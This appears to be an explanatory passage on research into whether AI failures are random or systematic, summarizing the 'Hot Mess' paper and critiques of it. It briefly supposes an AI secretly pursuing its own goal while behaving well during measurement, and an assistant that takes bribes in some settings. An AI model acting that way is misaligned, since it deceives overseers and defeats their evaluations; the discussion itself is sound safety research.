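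They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The random share of a model's errors was larger when it reasoned or acted for longer before finishing, even when they compared attempts at the same question. In larger Qwen3 models, the random share fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

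Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. They infer that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that, before reinforcement learning, language models are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose state changes according to a rule, and only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems optimize a fixed function. Developers have to train a model to act as an optimizer, just as they have to train it to pursue the right goals. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than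 the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for models trained on the wrong objective, because better training would make those models' errors more systematic.

Their use of "optimizer" is narrower than Yudkowsky's. A network that only continues texts still produces grammatical sentences, which are extremely rare among random strings of letters, so it could have many bits of optimization power by his measure. But they deny that it reliably pursues one fixed objective.

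### Objections to the error measure

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that error-incoherence has little to do with dangerous goals. A model that almost never fails could score close to 100% if its few errors were random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score zero. He also objected to the argument from rarity, because systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare and training produces them anyway. One of the paper's authors replied that this was the point, since every useful property takes work. But AI companies are doing that work by training models to complete long and difficult tasks.

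The authors conceded that the word "coherence" had misled readers, and that they had measured the consistency of errors across repeated attempts. They also agreed that they had overstated some implications for advanced AI. But they defended their central claim that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, so its errors would appear as bias. RobertM answered that such a system could behave well while people were measuring it. His reply is convincing for exam questions, because a hidden target would give a model little reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly.

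Random behavior can also serve a target. A commenter pointed out that in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to vary one's moves unpredictably, so an excellent player would look inconsistent from one game to the next.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the finding that models' answers vary more when their reasoning is longer. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answers to a multiple-choice question, while a long one could make any of them seem plausible. The correlation would then be real, but it would come from the question, whichever model was answering, and would be weak evidence about how models pursue goals.

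### Training a character in some situations but not others

Developers try to train an assistant to have a stable character, with values that hold in every conversation. But this training may change the assistant's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training might teach an assistant character to refuse bribes when it works for a bank but leave it willing to take them when it manages a warehouse. The character would then lack a target that persists across situations, even if it behaved consistently at the bank for years. The network might just have learned different habits for different settings, so this wouldn't show that it has a hidden target of its own. To support that claim, researchers would need to find the model steering towards the same unwanted outcome in many unrelated settings, and changing its methods when the old ones stopped working.
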